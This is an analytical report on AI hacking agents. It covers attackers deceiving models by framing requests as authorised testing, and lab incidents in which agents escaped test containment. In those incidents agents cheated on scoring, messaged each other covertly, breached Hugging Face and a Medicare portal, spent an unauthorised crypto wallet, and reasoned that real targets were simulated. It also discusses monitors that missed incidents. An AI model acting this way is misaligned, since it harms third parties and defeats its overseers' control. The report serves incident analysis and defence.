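Attackers also steal computing power. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then using those keys to run the agents that looked for more keys. Amazon, quoted by Greig, called this a "self-sustaining operation". Such an operation can grow without spending its own money if each stolen key leads, on average, to more than one new key. SecurityBrief describes a Google case in which an intruder entered a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services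 and requested more graphics hardware. Criminals would have little reason to steal computing power if it were free, so these thefts are some evidence that its price still limits large campaigns.

### Stolen and resold accounts

A stolen key may also give access to a closed model that is better than any model available for download. Amazon and Google each found this kind of theft in their own investigations, so the evidence for it is good. One of the October reports on attacks in Japan also describes an intruder seeking large amounts of cheap AI capacity.

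The NCSC has reported that attackers buy model access from illegal resellers. Google describes an underground service called Xanthorox, whose sellers present it as an independent model although it relies on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. A buyer may not know which model is answering, and could suddenly lose the service if a model's developer finds and closes the accounts behind it. These reports show that a market exists, but they don't provide a good estimate of how many attackers depend on resold access.

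Unauthorised users also reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders. Anthropic can revoke their access once it notices, but even a few days might be long enough for them to find some flaws and save the exploits.

### Lying to the model

An attacker with an ordinary account can lie about the purpose of a task. Google has seen attackers pose as students and researchers to get past refusals. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a series of break-ins carried out with Cairn. The attackers told the models that every job was authorised security testing, and neither Z.ai's GLM-5.2 nor the two DeepSeek models refused (Zorz, 2026, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*). The FBI also saw no safeguards at work in DeepSeek's Flash models when attackers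 described the task as penetration testing.

Some models are much harder to fool. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues had five copies of their small model invent deceptive requests and build on the ones that worked. They sent 225 requests each to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, asking for help with explosives, a phishing email or breaking into a computer. A human reviewer found usable harmful content in 45.8% of GPT-4o's answers and in none of Claude's. Two automated graders that scored every answer put GPT-4o at 43% to 44% and Claude at 5% to 12%. Both models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the size of the difference suggests that a developer's choices affect how easily a model can be fooled.

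Attackers can sometimes get around a model's safeguards without lying. In June 2026, the US government briefly restricted two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic, the trigger was a way around the safeguards that essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws, a request that honest programmers also make every day.

Deception is the best documented of these routes because investigators have recovered the attackers' instructions. It is also the cheapest, so it probably accounts for more attacks than theft or resale, but nobody has published a count of attacks by route.

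### What distillation passes on

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, helps attackers only indirectly, when a company uses it to improve a model that they can later download. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers on a very large scale, and The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports its figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Reported focus |
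|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | basic logic and alignment techniques |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not specified |

Anthropic traced the traffic to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, some of which used commercial proxy services to hide their users' locations. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which could easily pass for the activity of an ordinary busy customer.

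These figures come from a competitor of the accused companies. They are evidence of collection, but don't show how much the new models learned from it. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has alleged more specifically that Moonshot used the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3.

Distillation may not pass on every skill. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits because Anthropic's filters kept attack material out of the model's training data. UK AISI and CAISI did not draw that inference, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training the model for that task.

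Even if the inference is right, the gap may not last. A company can distil general skills such as coding and planning, then train the missing skill directly. Direct training of that kind worked well for GLM-5.3. Filters on a closed model's answers therefore seem more likely to delay the spread of the missing skill than to prevent it. They may do even less against attacks on badly maintained networks, where coding and persistence are most of what an agent needs.

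### How much skill attackers still need

The FBI says Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike goes further, saying in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that "now you only need the intent to be successful". Italy's cyber incident response team also thinks poorly organised attackers can now reach a level that used to require skilled people. The case Uren described, in which a hacker with little apparent expertise broke into 14 companies, supports all three claims.

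In the Cairn campaign, the attackers often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal, and they gained access or took data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. But Zorz reports several signs of skill. The attackers had modified Cairn and added a set of attack routines that the public version lacks. They seem to have compared models, bringing in a stronger one when a weaker one had failed against a target. They began one task with network addresses and shared passwords that someone must have collected beforehand. The campaign therefore doesn't show how many of the same organisations a beginner with the public version could have got into.

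The October report on attacks in Japan describes an even wider range of operators. The CyberStrikeAI user had automated almost everything. Another attacker led the operation personally and used a language model to plan and to build tools faster. A third, whom the investigators considered experienced, used AI only to write tools and scripts, and still ran an estimated six or more campaigns in ten months. Evidently, not all skilled attackers have handed their work to agents, and some may see no need to.

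Unit 42 concluded that the agents in the Cairn campaign increased the number of attacks but not their complexity, since they mostly exploited weak passwords, faulty login checks and flaws that were already public. It seems that beginners can now do much of what competent attackers could do before, at least against poorly secured targets. There is much less evidence that they can match the best attackers. ThreatRoundup notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the runs. Criminals also still have to turn stolen databases into money.

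Incident reports can't establish how much skill matters, because the attackers they cover aren't representative. Investigators learn most from attackers who leave their servers open to the internet. These attackers are probably less skilled than average, so the reports make attackers in general look less skilled than they are. Investigators learn almost nothing about beginners who install Artex, fail to break into anything and give up, so the reports also make the tools look easier to use successfully than they are.

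### What would show that skill still limits attackers

None of this evidence compares beginners who have an agent with similar beginners who don't. A controlled trial could do so on an isolated cyber range. Researchers would recruit people with no hacking experience as well as professional testers, and give half of each group, chosen at random, an agent. The others would have a web browser and the usual tools. The share of each group that broke in within, say, two days might look like either of these invented results:

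| Group | Without an agent | With an agent, if skill still matters | With an agent, if it no longer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2% | 15% | 58% |
| Professional testers | 40% | 60% | 60% |

A trial on beginners alone would not answer the question, because the agent helps them a great deal in both cases. The trial must also include professionals using the same agent. If 15% of beginners and 60% of professionals succeeded, fifteen to twenty people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Ruling out a small advantage, such as 58% against 60%, would take thousands. It would therefore be much easier to show that skill still matters than to show that it no longer does.

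The result would depend on the cyber range used. Skill may make no difference on a network full of default passwords and a large difference on one with current patches and a security team on duty, so researchers would need to test both. They should also record where beginners get stuck. If most fail while installing the software, the next version may fix the problem within weeks. If they fail because they can't tell which of an agent's findings are worth pursuing, the limit may last longer, at least until models can make that judgement reliably.

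Investigators could look for the same thing in real attacks. The logs on an attacker's recovered server may list every target, including those the attacker failed to break into. If skill still matters, operators who modify their tools and gather information in advance should break into a clearly larger share of comparable targets than those who run a public copy unchanged. Most copies of Artex would then produce few break-ins, and a small number of operators would account for most of the victims.

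## When operators lose control of their own agents

People who run Artex against strangers' networks mean to break in, but other operators have caused break-ins by accident. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each reported that models they were testing had acted against real people or organisations. Smaller operators may be doing worse, since these four have more money and expertise than almost anyone else who runs AI agents. However, laboratories also run their agents in ways that few other operators do.

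### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a flag. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

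The agents got around both limits. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of Modal Labs, another company, and broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

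None of this improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the flags, which they had obtained by cheating. They had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found each flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how agents found the flags.

OpenAI had several chances to notice that it had lost control of its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and saw agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know the significance of what the first team had seen. Hugging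 Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, almost eight weeks after the first sign.

OpenAI names four patterns in the models' behaviour that contributed:

- cheating to obtain a higher reward
- persisting with tasks that seemed impossible
- communicating without permission
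- adopting goals from other agents

The second is the easiest to see in the data. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Some agents declined to join the attack, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI adds a fifth cause, which is that it had not switched on its monitoring software for these tests. The software reads agents' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

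Many operators will have an employee who restarts the system without knowing that a colleague noticed something odd, even though few will run 1,200 agents on impossible hacking tasks.

### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

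These agents had no barrier to overcome. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the tests, had left a connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | After signs that the target was real |
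|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Identified the company as real in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Considered that the internet might be real, decided it was simulated and continued |
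| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The research model was the newest of the three. In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

Anthropic later withdrew much of this. In a longer assessment, it restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs to see what else they might have done. The research model usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic also regretted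 its claims about what the models believed, because it had based them on what the models wrote. It now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The three incidents happened in different scenarios, so they can't be used to rank the models. A simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident allows a fairer comparison. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet. Even so, 30% is far too high for an operator to rely on the model to stop itself.

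The longer assessment also disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The fourth case brings the total to seven runs.

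All four cases came from tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes them to a weakness in the testing supply chain rather than to four separate model failures. If so, the number of cases reflects how many tests shared one mistake more than how often agents overstep.

### Meta, AISI and OpenAI's other cases

The breach during a test of a Meta model also followed a misconfiguration. AISI's job is to test models for this kind of danger, but Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. Stokel-Walker adds in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents used deception in their unauthorised actions online.

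These tests all concerned hacking or safety. OpenAI's other cases matter more for ordinary operators because several began with harmless work. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. Not all were losses of containment. *AI Misalignment Incidents OpenAI Disclosed Include* (Blake, 2026) describes one in which a research model wrote instructions into its own notes to get around its constraints.

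The best documented case is the breach of an Australian government website, which *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

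OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response.

Two of OpenAI's other cases follow the same pattern. An agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site refused it access. In its reasoning, it repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent some of the money. It reasoned that anyone could have stolen the funds, so they were "effectively abandoned". This looks a lot like what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in a model from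 a different company.

Unwanted behaviour also appeared in everyday work. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused its own staff's access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had not caught. It restored limited access after adding monitoring and giving users more control.

Operators usually learned of these incidents late:

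| Incident | When it happened | When the operator knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | about a week |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | over two months |
| Anthropic's first three | April at the earliest | 24 July | up to almost four months |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | at least six months |

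The delay was shortest for the most conspicuous incident, which the victim had already announced. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, also discovered that agents had been leaving messages for each other on an obscure German wiki. It then found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission, according to Fortune (2026). The number of published cases is therefore a minimum, even for a company that has been searching its own records.

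### About four in 100,000

Anthropic's July review is the only one of these disclosures that gives both a number of incidents and a number of runs, so it allows a simple calculation:

**6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.0000426**

That is about four in 100,000 runs. With only six events, the usual 95% interval is about 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000. The true uncertainty is larger, because four of the six runs were repeats of one test against one company. Counting those four as a single event lowers the rate to about two in 100,000.

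The rate also depends heavily on which runs are counted in the denominator. Dividing all seven runs by the 481 million records in the wider search gives about 1.5 in 100 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower even though Claude's behavior is the same. A smaller denominator is just as reasonable, because Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and some of those may not have had a live connection. If only 1,000 had one (an invented figure), the rate among those would be 0.6%.

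The rate of four in 100,000 runs can't be reliably applied to other operators. If it held for 50,000 small operators who each ran an agent 100 times a year, there would be about 200 accidental break-ins annually, but the true number could be higher or lower for several reasons.

Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that customers get. It found that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The agents were also told to attack something, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Someone who uses a hosted agent for an hour to tidy a spreadsheet should face a much lower risk.

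On the other hand, the true rate could be higher, because Anthropic found the incidents by searching past records and its first search missed one. Anthropic had also intended to keep these agents off the internet, and presumably succeeded in many of the runs, whereas ordinary agents often need internet access to do their jobs. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for other operators. It does show that such accidents were rare per run, even with hacking tasks and no filters, but still happened over a large enough number of runs.

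### Why weaker operators might do worse

An agent has to do something outside its task before it can cause an accidental break-in. Technical limits must then fail to block it, and nobody must stop it in time. The chance that a run ends in an attack on a real system is roughly

**a = p × q × m**

Here p is the chance that the agent tries to enter a system outside its task, q is the chance that no technical limit prevents this, and m is the chance that nobody intervenes before it gets in. The argument about smaller operators is mainly about q and m. With these invented numbers, it holds for some of them and fails for others:

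| Operator | p | q | m | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory running hacking tests | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Small firm using an agent for office work | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 | about 1 in 12,000 |
| Small security firm running hacking tests | 1 in 50 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 | about 1 in 60 |

The office has very poor isolation and monitoring, but its agent rarely has a reason to break into anything, so its rate is slightly lower than the laboratory's. The small security firm gives its agent the laboratory's task with the office's precautions, and its rate is more than 150 times the laboratory's. Since neither q nor m can exceed one, worse isolation and monitoring could raise the laboratory's rate at most 200-fold in this example. The choice of model and task can change p by much more than that.

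### Which models break instructions

Small operators might also have a higher p if they use models that are worse at following rules. Pogorelec reports that when Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it remembered from training, the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach correct answers. Irregular advised organisations to test how reliably such a model obeys restrictions before giving it wider access. The model clearly failed to follow an instruction, but reciting forbidden code is very different from breaking into another company.

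Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

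| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All of these are closed models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst of the 20, but that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were worse still, so open weights alone don't explain the differences. The developer seems to matter more, as does the particular model, since Google's results range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

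OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier, had the best result. It has since done more to train its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, which may have helped. Customers of closed models get such improvements when they move to a newer version, but someone who keeps running weights downloaded in August does not.

Cheating on office tasks is probably related to loss of containment. The Hugging Face attack began as cheating, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But no one has shown that a model that cheats ten times as often will cause ten times as many break-ins.

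Closed models have also cheated on hacking tests. AISI tested five leading ones in July, and all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test by the security company Dreadnode of whether clear instructions reduce cheating. In it, 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, and all 1,518 runs were audited. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden actions and stated that cheating would mean automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which is more worrying for containment.

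A clear instruction is still worth including because it is easy to add and reduced cheating by about three quarters in this experiment. Anthropic thinks its agents would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. But an instruction in the prompt provides very little isolation on its own.

### How well ordinary operators isolate their agents

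The argument about weaker operators depends most on how they set up their agents, which is also where the evidence is weakest. A good survey would take a random sample of companies and check which systems the agents can reach, which passwords the agents hold and who reads their logs. No published survey of this kind supports the claim that most small operators isolate their agents badly, and there is only partial evidence for it.

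ThreatRoundup's count of exposed Artex control panels suggests that thousands of installations lacked basic protection. An exposed panel lets outsiders reach the agent, but it does not give the agent access to outsiders' systems. Operators who leave panels exposed may also be careless about limiting what their agents can reach, though the scans measured only the exposed panels. Some of these operators were also criminals who wanted their agents to reach other people's systems.

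The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes reports from ordinary developers that GPT-5.6 deleted their files and whole databases without permission. Most such cases are not losses of containment, because the agents damaged systems they already had access to. But they show that some operators let an agent delete a working database without asking anyone first. An operator who gives an agent that much freedom on its own systems may also let it hold a supplier's password.

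OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 conversations with AI systems that people posted on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, and the rate rose about fivefold over the six months. People post a conversation because something striking happened in it, so the sample is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. The increase is more informative, but growing use of agents and public interest in such stories could explain part of it.

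Even catalogues meant to cover real use depend on the AI laboratories. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, most of which probably happened in real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's documents about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more cases anonymously. Almost everything known about accidents with agents therefore comes from the operators who look hardest for them. The lack of reports from dental practices and small software firms may mean that their agents behave well or that nobody has checked.

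### Monitoring on a small budget

Small operators almost certainly monitor less. Few could repeat Anthropic's search of 481 million records, and The Next Web notes that even Anthropic took until August to find a case from January. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced automatic alerts for its researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A company with no one on call can't respond that quickly. If it starts an agent on Friday evening and reads the log on Monday morning, the agent could run unmonitored for more than 60 hours, longer than any of Anthropic's seven runs.

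However, a small operator who runs an agent twice a week can read every log, which a laboratory with millions of runs cannot. Knowing what to look for is harder. Anthropic tested software that checks a model's reasoning after the fact, and the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's own argument that everything was simulated. A small firm that uses one cheap model to supervise another could easily have the same problem.

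Customers of closed models get some help from the developer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation if the agent seems to be misinterpreting its instructions. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and advises customers to also require human approval for important actions. People who run downloaded weights have to provide both safeguards themselves. Whether a model is hosted or downloaded may therefore matter more for m than whether the company using it is large or small.

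### Smaller budgets and gentler tasks

The laboratories' accidents happened under conditions that should be less common elsewhere. OpenAI's agents had a great deal of computing power, some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked, and hundreds shared their discoveries. A company that runs a single agent with a spending limit can't easily reproduce these conditions.

A tight budget gives less protection against incidents like Anthropic's, each of which involved one agent working alone for 10 to 34 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy was also within that range, and almost any small firm could afford it. As prices fall, more operators will be able to afford runs that could lead to this kind of accident.

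The nature of the work probably protects them more. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. The Medicare case gives some reason for doubt, since that agent only had to research medical spending. But it was an internal model without the usual safeguards, which a customer could not have rented. The closest equivalent available to a customer is an open-weight model that can hack and has no filters.

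Accidental break-ins should also do less damage than criminal ones (a smaller d in the formula for total harm), because the agent doesn't demand a ransom or sell what it finds. But Opus 4.7 still deleted some of its victim's records, and Services Australia's security staff spent days confirming the flaw and repairing their systems. A victim can't tell at first whether the intruder is a criminal or an agent whose operator has lost control of it, so it has to assume the intruder is a criminal.

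The evidence supports most concern about small security firms, independent testers and hobbyists who give open-weight models hacking tasks on machines with internet access. They run the same kinds of tasks as the laboratories, but with weaker filters and probably weaker isolation. The laboratories' record gives much less reason to expect frequent break-ins by the hosted agents that companies use for office work. But so many companies use these agents that even a very low rate could produce more incidents in total.

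### Incident reports that would settle it

If operators published the number of runs along with the number of incidents, they could find out whether less secure operators have more accidents. OpenAI's 19 cases don't give a meaningful rate for other operators, because they come from a review of "billions" of training and test runs that were nothing like ordinary use. A useful incident report would state the model and version, whether its safeguards were on, the kind of task, and what the agent was allowed to access and what it accessed. It would also say when the incident happened, when it was discovered and who discovered it. Analysts could then compare large and small operators running the same model on the same kind of task.

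A small operator has too few runs to measure its own incident rate. If an agent has no incidents in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. To show that its rate is below four in 100,000, an operator would need 75,000 runs without an incident, which would take 750 years at 100 runs a year. But 750 similar operators could do it together in one year if they all kept logs and an outside auditor checked a random sample of the logs. Without the audit, operators could report zero incidents because they hadn't looked for any.

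Reports from victims would help to estimate how many incidents everyone misses. Suppose operators report 40 accidental break-ins in a year, victims report 30, and six appear on both lists. If the two lists are independent, operators have caught six of the victims' 30, or a fifth. Their own 40 would then also be about a fifth of the total:

**N ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 6 = 200**

Together the lists contain 64 different incidents, so about 136 would have gone unreported. These numbers are invented. The method tends to underestimate the total because noisy incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, are likely to appear on both lists, while quiet ones appear on neither.

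Current rules require only part of this information to be reported. According to Fortune (2026), the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two, but no US law required OpenAI to disclose its agents' use of the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the European rules may not cover models that a company uses only internally, and such a model carried out most of that attack. The reporting duty also falls on the model's developer, so a hobbyist who downloads the weights and loses control of the agent would not have to tell anyone under that rule, and the developer would have no way of knowing.

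## Whether attacks and losses have risen

Criminals almost certainly attempted more break-ins with AI hacking agents in the autumn of 2026 than before. Successful breaches also rose, at least in Japan, which has the most useful count. It is much less clear whether victims lost more money in total, because the agencies that warned about the attacks describe them but don't total the losses.

An attempt is an agent attacking a target, a breach is an attempt that gains access, and a loss is what the victim and its customers pay as a result. One can rise without the others. For example, an agent may attack a thousand websites and break into eighty, some of which may hold nothing worth stealing.

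### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into "a small number" of them.

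People chose the targets and built the harness. They split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then surveyed the networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made up some passwords and presented public information as secret.

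PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about the estimate. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender said the report lacked threat intelligence that others could verify, according to Gizmochina (2025). Anthropic also corrected its first account of the model's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The AI's share of the work is also hard to define. If a model types nine out of ten commands but a person picks every target and decides what to steal, the attack can fairly be described as both "90% AI" and "led by humans".

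The campaign is still a useful comparison because a well-resourced group used a closed model to attack about thirty organisations, and a year later a single criminal attacked forty times as many websites.

### One hacker and 1,200 websites

Starting around 2 October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen copies of the open-source agent software Cairn that criminals were using and had accidentally left open to the internet, which let Fagerland watch them work. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the most prolific of these operators, a Chinese-speaking hacker who had started on 25 September.

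The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, outlining some preferred tactics, and left almost everything else to the agents. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 online shops and other commercial sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and had breached sites belonging to about 100 companies. The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, the engine manufacturer Cummins and the appliance company SharkNinja.

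A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. If failed attempts took as long, which they may not have, the agents worked about 27,600 hours in three weeks, with an average of about 55 attempts running at once. One person working eight-hour workdays would need almost 14 years to match that.

Some of the work impressed Fagerland, who has almost three decades of experience. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the public application, so they searched records for related systems, came across an exposed control panel and spent hours working out how to make it run their commands. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland said, meaning that it was beyond people who only run other people's tools.

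The losses are much harder to establish than the breaches. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took, if any. Deere had no indication that the intruder had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja said the affected site was standalone and held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses confirmed a breach, and the other companies did not reply.

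### The arithmetic of a $50 breach

The success rate is 100 ÷ 1,200, or about 8%. Fagerland estimated that the agents used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens, so

**cost per attempt = $5,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ $4.20**

**cost per breach = $5,000 ÷ 100 = $50**

Both results are rough. The first number is for websites and the second is for companies, and a company may own several sites. The agents were also still working when Fagerland counted, so the count excludes any later break-ins and the final success rate may be higher than 8%.

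The $50 covers only the model. It leaves out the servers that ran the agents, any connections the hacker rented to hide where the attacks came from, and the hacker's time. It also leaves out the risk of prison and the cost of turning access into money, which can mean finding a buyer, negotiating a ransom or laundering the proceeds. Cairn was free, but somebody spent time building it. On the other hand, a hacker with stolen model accounts may have paid much less than $5,000.

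Suppose, using invented figures, that servers and connections cost another $1,000 and the hacker spent 80 hours on the campaign at $50 an hour. The total would be $10,000, or $100 for each of the hundred breaches. If only ten breaches gave the hacker anything to sell, each of those would have cost $1,000. That is still cheap compared with skilled human labour, but it is twenty times the headline figure and closer to the one a criminal would care about.

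The figure also depends heavily on how often the agents get in. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (August 2026) described another Chinese-speaking attacker, whose agent went after 460 targets through flaws in business software such as Citrix NetScaler and Apache Tomcat and obtained login cookies from three systems. At that success rate, the September hacker's $5,000 would have bought about eight breaches at some $640 each.

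| Campaign | Attempts | Breaches | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, September 2025 | about 30 organisations | "a small number" | unknown |
| DeepSeek agent, reported August 2026 | 460 targets | 3 systems | 0.7% |
| Cairn, from 25 September 2026 | over 1,200 websites | about 100 companies | about 8% |
| Cairn, a separate set of break-ins | at least 19 organisations | 10 organisations | at most 53% |

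The table does not establish a trend. The gap between 0.7% and 8% is far too large to be chance, but the attackers used different software on different kinds of target, and "success" ranges from stealing a few cookies to running commands on a server. In the last case, the attackers had already gathered some addresses and passwords. No single success rate for AI hacking agents will be much use for forecasting breaches.

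### Card thieves, extortionists and OpenCode

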